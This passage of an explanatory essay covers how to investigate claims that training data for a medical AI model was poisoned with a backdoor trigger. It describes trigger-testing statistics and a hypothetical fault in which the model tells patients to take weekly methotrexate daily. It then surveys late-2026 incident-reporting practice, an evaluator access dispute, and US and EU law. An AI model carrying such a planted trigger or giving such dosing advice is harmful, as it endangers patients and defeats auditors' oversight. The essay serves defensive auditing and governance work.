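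If every dose is correct, the handler can publish a verdict that the claim, as written, is refuted. Twenty trials would have only about a one in a million chance of missing a trigger that worked in half of all notes, but about a 12% chance of missing one that worked in a tenth of them. The verdict should therefore state how often a trigger would have to work for the test to be likely to detect it.

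The author might reply that the drug name works only alongside a second word, which is a new claim. If the author supplies the word, the handler can test the claim the same afternoon. If not, she records it as undecidable and says she would reopen the case if given the word. The hospital can use the model in other wards and keep the dose check, which it needed anyway.

The test might instead show that the model tells patients to take methotrexate every day when the prescription says once a week. The handler confirms the fault at once, and the hospital stops using the model for patients who take that drug. She then asks for the training documents that mention the drug. Hundreds of near-identical pages that appeared in the same week under invented names would be strong evidence that someone planted them. A common mistake copied across old websites would point to an accident. If the company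 deleted the data before the post appeared, the fault is still confirmed, but the tampering claim may be impossible to settle.

### Where practice stands in late 2026

AI developers are adopting parts of this approach, mainly to deal with models that misbehave. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still working on a framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards for research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage.

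OpenAI also has a process for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a suspected case. The company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, can take longer. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

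Deadlines and a route for appeals would be just as useful for tampering claims. An employee could probably use the process in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* if a poisoned model had visibly misbehaved. But the framework is about the behaviour of models, so it is a poor fit for a claim that a colleague planted documents that have had no visible effect so far. OpenAI also runs the process itself, which would do little to reassure someone who suspected its managers.

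Outside assessors could offer more reassurance. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. The programme's protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. He finds that plausible, but says the programme falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

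A dispute about the programme began within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had said that six of its staff would spend four months assessing models throughout training, evaluations and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), other researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

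Nobody has alleged tampering here, but the dispute shows the value of a term Apollo had secured in the agreement, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, outsiders might have assumed that the audit covered much more than it did. Publishing the exact scope both sides had agreed on would probably settle most of the argument.

The law deals with some actual tampering but much less with unproven claims. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count only if they result in death or injury. Members of the public can also submit reports. The act protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents if they reasonably believe they are reporting a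 catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The largest developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel. A contractor who reported planted documents at a small medical AI company would probably fall outside these protections. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as those that lead to death or serious harm to health. The voluntary code of practice for these providers also sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report violations of the act if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They don't have to prove their case first, so an honest accuser without a working trigger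 could be protected.

OpenAI's governance framework addresses both the California and EU laws. Under its incident plan, monitoring systems, employees and users can report a possible incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A tampering claim could come through any of these routes. But the laws mainly cover incidents that have happened, and they don't specify what evidence each side should provide or what a developer should do when nobody can settle the claim. Lawmakers could close part of that gap by requiring developers to keep evaluation logs and auditors to publish a hash of the weights before testing.
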